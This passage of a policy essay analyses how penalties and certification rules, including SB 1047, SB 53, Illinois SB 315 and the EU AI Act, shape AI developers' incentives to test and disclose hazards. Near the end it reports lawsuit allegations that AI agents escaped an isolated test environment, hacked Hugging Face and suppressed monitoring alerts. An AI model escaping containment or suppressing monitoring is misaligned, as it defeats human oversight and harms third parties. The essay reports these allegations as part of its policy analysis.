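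Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey company, imported and sold more than 33,000 air conditioners between 2008 and 2014. A faulty drain motor could short-circuit and set them on fire. In November 2010 the company told the CPSC that it knew of two fires and had stopped selling the product. Prosecutors said it knew of at least 16 and was still selling it. In August 2016 a woman died in a fire that began in one of the units. The company didn't recall them until 2021.

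Royal Sovereign, which has now closed, agreed to a civil penalty of $16.025 million, the statutory maximum, and pleaded guilty in August 2025 to wilfully failing to report. On 28 April 2026 a court fined it another $8 million and ordered it to pay $395,786 to victims, according to Mondaq's *Criminal Sentencing In Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026).

These sums look large for 33,000 air conditioners, but the company could have expected to escape punishment. If refunds had cost $300 a unit, a recall would have cost about $10 million. Compared with the civil penalty alone, a recall would have been cheaper only if the chance of punishment was above 62%. Lawsuits and prosecution would lower that threshold. The criminal case also depended on the company having known about the fires and understated them. It shows that the law can punish a company for lying, but it is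 little evidence of how the law treats a company that never looked for hazards.

A pending case is closer to the problem of ignorance. In December 2025 the Justice Department sued the toolmaker Stanley Black & Decker over late reports about two products, one of them a utility bar that could snap during use. Mondaq's *DOJ Files Complaint Against Stanley Black & Decker* summarises the allegations. The company received reports of broken bars from 2016, and customers returned at least 2,500 bars to one large retailer, many because they had broken. It reported the hazard in May 2019, after learning that the retailer had told the CPSC about an injury.

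If the allegations are right, the delay ended because the retailer had its own duty to report. A manufacturer that might otherwise stay silent has to consider that retailers see the returns too. When an AI developer keeps its test results in-house, no outside party with a separate duty to report sees them.

How much companies fear the CPSC also depends on its ability to find violations. Its budget request for the 2026 fiscal year covered 459 full-time employees, down from about 545 in 2024, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions*. The agency still collects large penalties. In 2026 it announced that Johnson Health Tech Trading would pay $16.875 million for failing to report immediately that one of its treadmills could make users fall. But such cases often concern reports that were due years earlier, so they don't show how likely the agency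 is to catch a company that stays silent today.

### Wilful blindness and duties to test

The CPSC standard requires companies to handle the information they receive with care, but it doesn't clearly require them to look for hazards that nobody has complained about. A company that doesn't test a product and receives no complaints about it may therefore avoid a penalty.

Under a separate doctrine called wilful blindness, courts can treat people as knowing a fact they deliberately avoided learning. The US Supreme Court set out the conditions in 2011 in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a patent case in which a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it, so carelessness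 or even recklessness isn't enough.

The developer in the example would probably not be found wilfully blind. It puts the chance of danger at 10%, which few people would call a high probability, and a court might not consider skipping a test a deliberate action. Society would still want the test at any probability above about 0.3%. The doctrine may even discourage quick preliminary checks. A developer whose estimate rose from 10% to 60% after such a check would be closer to wilful blindness if it then stopped looking.

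The law can instead require the test. If the developer has to run the perfect test, it pays $3 million on average under either liability rule and can no longer save money by staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could regulate testing perfectly, because disclosure would then no longer reduce testing, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. For example, American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but don't have to use a heavier one or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

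Such rules work for hazards that a regulator can name in advance, but a company can comply with all the rules and remain ignorant of other hazards. Requiring an outside tester at least stops the company from choosing an easy test. Children's products, for example, must pass initial tests at a laboratory approved by the CPSC (Eisenberg 2026, *CPSC Compliance*). The remaining option is to penalize ignorance directly, as in the proposal to fine polluters more heavily if they haven't audited themselves. Courts would then have to decide how much testing was enough.

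### Whether disclosure duties change testing in practice

There is little direct evidence on how much these incentives matter. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of research on disclosure, concentrates on healthcare, education and finance, and reviews how third-party disclosure affects consumers' choices and sellers' behavior. When a third party measures quality, the seller can't prevent a bad result by declining to test. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 2000 study by Alan Mathios of a switch from voluntary to compulsory disclosure, but it measured what consumers bought rather than whether firms tested.

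No published study seems to have measured whether a duty to disclose hazards made firms test less, perhaps partly because tests that firms choose not to run leave no record. A researcher would need firms' internal testing budgets from before and after a new duty, along with those of similar firms that the duty didn't cover. Firms that were avoiding knowledge of hazards would have little reason to share this data. The theory shows that the incentive exists and which rules make it stronger, but the size of the effect is unknown.

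## California's SB 1047 and certification under penalty of perjury

In 2024 California legislators considered a certificate much like the one in the first example. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, originally would have exempted an AI developer from most of the bill's duties if the developer certified, under penalty of perjury, that it could rule out dangerous capabilities in a model it was about to train. The legislature removed that certificate in June and the perjury penalty in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Because it never took effect, both sides' claims about its incentives are untested predictions.

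### What a developer had to certify

The March version applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations or expected to perform about as well as such a model. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, includes Wiener's estimate that the largest models of the time were at about a tenth of that figure, and he was aiming the bill at the next generation.

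Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable any of the following, in a way that would be significantly more difficult without a covered model:

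- an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties, or the making of such a weapon
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million of damage or more
- damage on the same scale by a model that acts on its own in ways that would be crimes if a human did them
- other threats to the public that are about as serious.

A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on new data.

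The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, wanted to remove the $500 million thresholds because developers would find them extremely hard to assess in early tests. The thresholds also allowed self-serving estimates. A developer that knew its model could help attack a power grid might persuade itself that the damage would total only $400 million, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the developer believed otherwise.

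A developer that made the determination had to send a sworn certificate, with its reasons, to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. In April the determination became a "limited duty exemption" in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). By 5 June the Legislature had also relaxed the test to require "reasonable assurance", which didn't mean full or practical certainty, that the model had no hazardous capability and wouldn't come close to one. The June version covered only models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power.

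A model also qualified for exemption if it was no more capable than another exempt model, or than a smaller model that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities. This would have saved work on models less capable than the leading ones, but developers could have used one wrong exemption to justify several more.

### What happened if it didn't certify

A developer could train its model without certifying, but it first had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety protocol that named specific tests. It couldn't begin training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

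After training, the developer had to run the tests. If the results were good enough, it could claim the exemption then. If not, it could still release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and certify its compliance every year.

In the June version, this annual certificate also had to be signed under penalty of perjury, by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. So an executive who declined the exemption still had to make a sworn statement, but a different one. The annual certificate had to describe the hazardous capabilities that the model had or "may reasonably possess", and assess the risk that the developer's precautions were insufficient. An uncertain executive could sign that honestly. It is close to the form imagined earlier, on which a developer gives the probability of danger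 instead of a yes or no.

Only developers without an exemption had to test their models after training. A developer that certified before training could therefore skip the tests most likely to show that its certification was wrong, although it still had to re-evaluate its procedures periodically.

### Three developers with a wrong certificate

Suppose three developers each wrongly certify that a model is safe. One made an honest mistake, one was careless, and one lied.

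The bill had a safe harbour for developers that made a good-faith error. A developer would be treated as having complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped. This would protect a developer that discovered its mistake quickly. But users may discover what a model can do months after its release, when the 30 days would have passed. The developer's position would then depend on whether its original determination had been "unreasonable".

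A determination was unreasonable if the developer got it wrong because it had ignored weaknesses in its testing or reasonably foreseeable risks. The exemption would then not have applied. The developer would have been in breach of all the duties it thought it had escaped, and the state attorney general could have sought civil penalties.

A risk counted as foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had already been identified by another developer with a comparable model, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a federal agency), the Frontier Model Division, or a testing or standards body that either agency cited. A developer couldn't claim ignorance of a problem that others had found. The rule had two weaknesses, though. It would have required least of the developer with the most advanced model, because nobody else would have had a comparable model to learn from. It also didn't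 require the other developer to have published its finding, so a careful firm might have had to answer for a risk found only in a rival's confidential test.

The perjury penalty was aimed at developers that lied. The maximum sentence for perjury in California is four years, according to *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* by Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill. A developer that lied would probably have faced civil penalties too. It might have argued that a danger only it knew about wasn't "foreseeable", since the definition referred to what others had found, but a court would be unlikely to accept that a developer can have reasonable assurance against a danger it knows exists. The bill also protected employees who reported violations to the attorney general, which would have made lies harder to hide.

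Under the wording of SB 1047's certificate, slightly more certifications would count as lies than in the first example. In that example, a developer that saw a 30% chance of danger could tick "safe" without lying. Under SB 1047, the same developer would be lying if it signed, because it would know that it couldn't reasonably exclude the danger. The case is less clear at 3%, because the developer could sign and later say, truthfully, that it had considered 3% low enough.

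### The fines on a $100 million model

The March version capped the civil penalty at 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for any later one. By June the base appears to have changed to the market price of the computing power used in training. On a base of $100 million, the maximum fine would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one.

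The earlier reporting threshold, D / (q·F), applies here if claiming the exemption counts as ticking "safe" and D is the extra cost of accepting the full duties. Let q be one half for a careless developer, and suppose that the full duties would prevent $500 million of harm if the danger is real:

| Extra cost of full duties (D) | Threshold, first violation | Threshold, later violation | Society's threshold |
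| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | always claims the exemption | always claims the exemption | 4% |
| $2 million | 40% | 13% | 0.4% |
| $200,000 | 4% | 1.3% | 0.04% |

The fine for a first violation is $10 million, a tenth of what the model cost. A fine that matched society's threshold would be $1 billion, a hundred times as much. Tying the penalty to the model's cost made it affordable for the developer, but a model's cost has little to do with how much harm it can do.

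On top of the fine, a court could order the developer to delete the model after an injury, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety. If deletion cost the developer another $100 million, the threshold with D at $20 million would fall to 36%. Courts could also award damages to the people harmed, and adding $500 million for these would lower the threshold to 6.6%, close to society's 4%. Most of the deterrence would therefore have come from damages, which victims can already sue for under ordinary tort law. A developer still can't pay more than it has, which limits how much damages for mass casualties can deter it.

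### Would anyone have signed?

Opponents argued that nobody can rule out dangerous capabilities in a model that doesn't exist yet, that a mistake could mean prison, and that developers would therefore leave California or refuse to certify. The evidence for these claims varies a lot, so they need separate answers.

Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, said it was impossible to make a sworn statement about a model's hazards before training it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The California Chamber of Commerce described a catch-22 in which a developer had to train a model to learn whether it was safe, but couldn't train it until it knew. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, opponents complained that the exemption would make developers "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their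 models.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that a developer only had to decide whether it could make the determination. If it couldn't, it could still train the model under the full duties. The committee thought most developers would be unable to make the determination. The opponents were therefore right that few developers of advanced models could honestly certify in advance, but this would not have stopped them from training. Their complaint about guarantees is also hard to reconcile with the June wording, which ruled out a standard of certainty.

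The claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" is mostly wrong. It appeared in a letter organised by the startup accelerator Y Combinator, as reported in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Wiener replied on 1 July in an open letter, SafeSecureAI's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), that perjury requires someone to make a statement knowing that it is false, so "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Wrong predictions about a model and harms that it causes are not perjury either. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), from the think tank Brookings, reached the same conclusion, noting that a perjury conviction in California requires the defendant to have wilfully stated that something was true while knowing it was false.

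Some opponents chose their words more carefully. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* warned that "misrepresenting" a model's capabilities could lead to jail, which is correct if the misrepresentation is deliberate. Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, imagined a hacker who writes his own malicious code and asks a chatbot only for a polished email, which he uses to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball suggested that prosecutors might investigate the chatbot's developer for perjury. Their case would be weak because they would have to show that the developer knew its certificate was false. An attacker can also get a polished email from many sources, so the ability to write one would hardly count as a hazardous capability. But an investigation can be expensive even if it doesn't lead to charges.

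Suppose fear of prison had led every developer to over-report, by declining the exemption and accepting the full duties even for models that were almost certainly harmless. If the duties cost $2 million per model, ten developers who did this needlessly for one model each would waste $20 million. That is much less than the cost of ending AI development in California.

Moving the company wouldn't have helped either, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. Wiener also argued that people had predicted an exodus whenever California regulated an industry, and that it had never happened. That's weaker evidence, since the earlier laws imposed different duties and penalties. A developer could still have avoided the bill by keeping its models out of the state. Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, raised this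 possibility in an August letter to Wiener, along with the risk that firms would incorporate elsewhere. A developer might give up its Californian customers to save $20 million on safeguards and delay if it expected to earn $10 million from them, but not if it expected to earn $50 million.

### The Assembly deletes the exemption

By the time Wiener wrote his letter, the bill no longer contained the exemption. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 18 June, committee staff called it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model before it exists, and quoted the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 argument. They added that because the bill rested on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky, it made little sense to exempt some of them completely.

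The committee's amendments required every developer of a covered model to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks before release. From 2028, developers would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. The amendments closed another loophole in the earlier text, which would have let a developer avoid most duties by copying its own model to different hardware and claiming that the copy was a "derivative".

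A supporter of the bill could reasonably object that deleting the exemption raised costs without making anyone safer. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of a hazardous capability, and the full duties cost $2 million and would prevent $500 million of harm if the capability were present. The duties are then worth $500,000 on average, so requiring them loses society $1.5 million. An honest developer would have claimed the exemption and saved the money. The loss would grow as computing became cheaper and more developers trained models that were large by 2024 standards but ordinary for their time.

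The committee acknowledged that models at the 10^26 threshold might turn out to be harmless, and proposed letting the Frontier Model Division change the threshold starting in 2027. That would exempt whole classes of harmless models without relying on the developer's word, though more slowly and less precisely than a certificate for each model.

Whether the deletion improved safety depends on how many developers would have wrongly claimed the exemption. The low fines and the lack of compulsory tests for exempt models suggest that some would have. After the deletion, those developers could no longer certify a model early and not check it again. It's less clear that the deletion much affected the largest developers, since they had already publicly promised to test their models.

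### Ambitious prosecutors and nervous executives

After the exemption was removed, the perjury penalty still applied to what developers told the state about their compliance. In his reply, Wiener explained what a prosecutor would have to prove but didn't address what an executive might fear before a jury had heard the case. Brookings mentions a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury provision against developers. This is a more serious argument than the claim that honest mistakes are crimes.

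After a catastrophe, the public would want someone to blame, and a prosecutor would have the developer's internal messages. Engineers who test a model thoroughly write down many doubts about it, most of them unimportant in the end. In hindsight, one of those doubts could look like proof that the executive knew the certification was false. The developers that tested most would therefore have left the most evidence, like the securities firm that records its brokers' calls. A cautious executive might respond by asking for fewer tests or fewer written reports.

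The executive from the first example owns 1% of the company and would give up $20 million to avoid a conviction. Claiming the exemption saves the company $20 million, of which her share is $200,000, so she would decline to sign an honest certificate if the chance of a wrongful conviction were above 1%. If the model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and she would be charged only after one, half of all catastrophes would have to end with an innocent executive convicted to reach that threshold. That seems unlikely, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely prove it, according to Brookings. If she would give up $200 million to avoid a conviction, one in 20 would be enough, which is more plausible after a disaster with mass casualties. A long prosecution would also do her great harm, even if it ended in acquittal.

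The difficulty of proving perjury would have helped dishonest executives as well. If a lying executive faces the same one-in-1,000 chance of conviction as the finance chief, her expected cost from the threat is $20,000, while the lie saves her $200,000. Under these assumptions, the threat of a perjury charge wouldn't have frightened many honest signers or stopped many dishonest ones. It might have worked in other ways, such as making executives ask more questions before signing, but that effect is hard to estimate.

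### Civil liability and the veto

In August the legislature replaced the criminal penalty with civil penalties for false statements, as described in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Brookings thought this might make little difference because perjury convictions are so rare. A civil case is generally easier to prove than a criminal one, so someone who lied might have been more likely to pay a penalty, but nobody would have gone to prison.

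Another August amendment probably mattered more. The AI developer Anthropic had asked for a change in when the attorney general could sue, and according to Brookings the final bill allowed suits only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. Previously, the attorney general could have acted against negligent safety practices before any harm. (Wiener's July letter had already described the bill as requiring a catastrophe first, but in the June text that kind of condition applied to injunctions and deletion orders, not to fines.) The amendment moved the bill from penalizing the dangerous act towards penalizing the harm. As in the example of the substandard chemical tank, by the time a firm is penalized for harm, it may no longer be able to pay.

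The legislature also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. Brookings expected this to make the law more predictable but probably less demanding.

The bill that the California Legislature passed at the end of August no longer exempted developers who declared a model harmless. It required developers to publish a safety protocol, hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and send the attorney general a statement of compliance.

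Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. His objection did not concern certification or perjury. He then convened a group of experts on frontier AI, and Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, which the California State Senate presented as turning the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law.

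## Penalties in the frontier AI laws now enacted

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and what they found, and the state can fine them for false statements about either. It does not require any developer to certify that a model is harmless. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common state-level model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses computing power to identify the largest models and requires their developers to test them.

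### Four laws compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047, and defines a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

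| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act, largest models) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What developers must state | Risk assessments and results at release; risks from internal use every three months; incidents within 15 days | Risk assessments and results at release; incidents within 72 hours | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | That a model has reached the computing threshold; test results; serious incidents |
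| Errors punished | False statements, missing reports, breaking one's own framework | False statements, missing reports | Modelled on California's | Missing notifications, skipped tests or safeguards, incorrect information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not confirmed | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
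| State of mind | Good-faith, reasonable statements exempt | Modelled on California's | Modelled on California's | Intent or negligence |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Incident reports go to the attorney general and the emergency-management agency | European Commission |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

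California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides whether a model is dangerous and how it responds if so. The framework must cover ten topics, but the developer sets its own danger thresholds and chooses its own tests. SB 53 also forbids smaller developers of frontier models from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) covers only large developers.

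### How the California penalty shrank

In July 2025, SB 53 would have banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with no exception for honest mistakes, but it left the penalty amount blank. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing that month, proposed compulsory outside audits from 2030. By September, amendments had exempted any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped the audits. The committee listed these among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

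New York also reduced its penalties. The legislature originally passed maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but amendments cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

In the earlier SB 1047 example, three developers wrongly certified a model, one through an honest mistake, one through carelessness and one by lying. Under SB 53's July text, all three could have owed a penalty for a false statement. The honest developer would then have had the same reason as a nervous bank to exaggerate the danger or say as little as it could. Under the final text, the honest developer owes nothing, but the careless one is still liable because a statement must be reasonable as well as sincere. SB 53 is therefore stricter than the criminal rule for company accounts, which punishes only executives who knew their certificate was wrong.

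SB 53 sets no minimum amount of testing, so a court would probably judge whether a developer's claim was reasonable by what other developers do. If the whole industry tests too little, a claim based on little testing may still look reasonable. Developers can also protect themselves by making narrow statements. Instead of saying that a model is harmless, which could be false, a developer can say that it "failed our 200 questions about nerve agents," which is true even if 200 questions were far too few. The attorney general would then have to argue that the narrower statement was misleading.

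The ban also covers knowingly exaggerating a model's danger, for example to gain publicity. A developer that truthfully says it can't rule out a danger doesn't break the ban, so an uncertain developer doesn't have to choose between "safe" and "dangerous".

Other amendments reduced what the public learns. The July draft would have required developers to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, but they now send these confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services. The draft would also have required a developer to publish its reasons if it released a model despite a catastrophic risk.

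### A $1 million penalty against the cost of delay

Let D again be the cost of reporting a danger, q one half, and the penalty for a false alarm zero. Suppose that a report would prevent $1 billion of harm, about the smallest amount of damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The developer's reporting threshold, D / (q·F), is then:

| Cost of reporting (D) | Maximum penalty of $1 million | Maximum penalty of $10 million | Society's threshold |
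| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200,000 | 40% | 4% | 0.02% |
| $2 million | never reports | 40% | 0.2% |
| $20 million | never reports | never reports | 2% |

If each day of delay costs the developer $1 million, the present penalty outweighs the cost of a delay of at most 12 hours, even when the developer is certain of the danger. The earlier maximum would have outweighed the cost of a delay of up to five days. Matching society's threshold would require a penalty of $2 billion. $1 million is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

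The maximum applies to each violation, so a lie repeated in several documents might cost several million dollars, although SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. It would take more than 40 to outweigh a $20 million delay. The chance of paying may also be well below one half. Only the attorney general can sue over the statement, and has to show that it was dishonest or unreasonable. SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue for noncompliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

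SB 53 doesn't itself require developers to delay a dangerous model. The $20 million arises only if the developer's own framework promises safeguards or a delay once a model crosses some threshold. Breaking that promise is also a violation, and a 2026 dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had broken one. But a developer can weaken its framework before the release, and then it only has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The penalty for broken promises also gives developers a reason to promise little in the first place.

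A heavy fine for a breach can discourage firms from reporting it, which is an argument for keeping that fine low. But Livernois and McKenna also relied on a heavy fine for concealment, and SB 53 caps both fines at $1 million. If a developer has skipped $20 million of promised safeguards, confessing would cost it $21 million, including the fine for the broken promise. If q is one half, confessing would be cheaper than concealment only if the extra penalty for concealment were more than $21 million.

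*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That speed is a reason not to prescribe safeguards too early, but it is a weaker reason to keep the penalty for lying small, because a transparency law depends on developers publishing accurate information.

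### Heavier costs outside the statute

A developer that lies about a danger may lose far more than $1 million, because customers may leave, a court may order it to change its practices, and victims may sue. SB 53 leaves those legal remedies in place. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes its duties cumulative with those under other laws.

Suppose a discovered lie would cost the developer $100 million in lost business and $300 million in damages, and that q is still one half. With D at $20 million, the developer's reporting threshold is 10%. Adding SB 53's $1 million penalty lowers the threshold by less than 0.03 percentage points. Most of the incentive to be honest therefore comes from customers and tort law.

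Honest developers can bear these costs too. A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm, and a published warning is good evidence of that. A developer may therefore pay more because it admitted a danger, as the Colorado brewery did after disclosing its emissions.

The first large California case shows how this can happen. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office claimed the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

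Some of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI itself, so a rival that reads the complaint might decide to publish less. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites the company's report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and its published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI also told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

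But silence wouldn't necessarily have protected OpenAI. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the break-in, and Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI before he sued. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and of not answering detailed questions. OpenAI replies that it has been transparent about the incident and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

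In the suit, Bonta asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. California courts have sometimes counted every person misled as a separate violation, in which case a million misled customers would cost each defendant $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants an injunction and any profits that OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct. If delay costs $1 million a day, an injunction that delayed a major model by two months would cost $60 million.

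Other states are also using general laws. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a June suit that claims negligence and strict liability, among other things, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Under strict liability, OpenAI would owe damages for a defective product even if it hadn't known of the defect. The suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so his own money is at stake.

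### The European rules

The first test in the EU's AI Act is the computing power used to train a model, which a developer can calculate without judging whether the model is dangerous. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

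When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument if the developer hasn't supported it well enough, and the model is then still classified as posing systemic risk.

This arrangement gives the developer a reason to test. Suppose the duties attached to the class cost €20 million, and a model has a 90% chance of being harmless. If a €1 million test gives a good result, the Commission might accept it as evidence 80% of the time. Testing then avoids €14.4 million in duty costs on average. A developer that hasn't tested has little evidence to support its argument, so it pays the full €20 million. Developers may still choose easy tests, so the Commission's ability to judge the evidence matters.

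Developers in the class must also evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking its duties. The same maximum applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. If q is one half and reporting costs €20 million, that company's threshold is 13%. Under a $1 million penalty, it would never report.

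The AI Act also has a "high-risk" class, defined by what an AI system is used for, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets credit. A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task such as sorting applications by date. The provider must document its reasons before selling the system and give them to national authorities on request. It can't exempt a system that profiles people. The EU has postponed the duties for most of these uses until December 2027.

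No regulator has to approve the exemption in advance. A provider that misclassifies a system to avoid its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Giving the authorities incorrect information carries a lower maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1%.

Suppose a company with a turnover of €2 billion has wrongly exempted a system, and an authority asks about it. If the company admits the breach, it may be fined up to €60 million. If it lies and the authority finds out, it may be fined up to €80 million, which includes €20 million for the lie. At these maximums, admitting the breach has the lower expected fine only if the chance of discovery is above 75%. Authorities must consider cooperation when they set fines, so an honest company would probably pay less. If cooperation halved its fine to €30 million, the threshold would fall to 37.5%.

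### Developers that don't look

None of the three American laws sets a minimum standard for testing, so a developer that tests very little may owe nothing. In the earlier example, a developer whose model had a 10% chance of being dangerous had to decide whether to buy a $1 million test. If SB 53's $1 million fine were the only penalty and q were one half, the expected penalty for skipping the test would be at most $50,000.

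The deadline for reporting incidents has a similar weakness. In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and its deadlines start later. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, lists "discover" among the undefined terms that companies should define for themselves.

SB 53 makes it harder for large developers to ignore risks their employees have already found, though it doesn't help if the developer never ran the test that would reveal them. These developers must give staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks, and officers and directors must receive the reports at least once a quarter, except where a report accuses one of them. A chief executive would then struggle to claim that nobody had told her. The act also forbids retaliation against safety staff who go to the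 attorney general or a federal authority, but the final amendments removed this protection for contractors.

A developer that discovers an incident isn't fined simply for reporting it, and California exempts the report from public-records requests. These protections reduce the harm a developer risks by admitting an incident. But SB 53 has no safe harbour to stop the attorney general from using the report against the developer.

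The European rules for the largest models handle both problems better. Skipping the required tests is itself a violation, and admitting that a model poses a systemic risk usually adds no duties, because the model is already in that class due to the computing power used to train it. By contrast, a provider that concedes that its system is high-risk takes on all the duties it would otherwise have avoided, and the AI Act doesn't require it to run any particular test before deciding.

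### Outside auditors in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law goes further than California's and New York's by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader shift from disclosure to verification.

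Audits raise q, the chance that someone discovers and proves a false statement. Suppose q is 10% without audits, and an auditor would expose half of the false statements that nobody else would. Then q rises to 55%. If the penalty is $1 million, as in California, the expected penalty rises from $100,000 to $550,000. Even if the auditor caught every false statement, the expected penalty would be only $1 million, still far below the $20 million cost of a delay.

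Audits matter more when detection leads to larger losses. If a discovered lie costs the developer $500 million in damages and lost business, the same audit raises the expected loss from $50 million to $275 million. With D at $20 million, the threshold then falls from 40% to about 7%. Illinois' audits may therefore strengthen the deterrent from tort law more than the deterrent from the state's own penalty.

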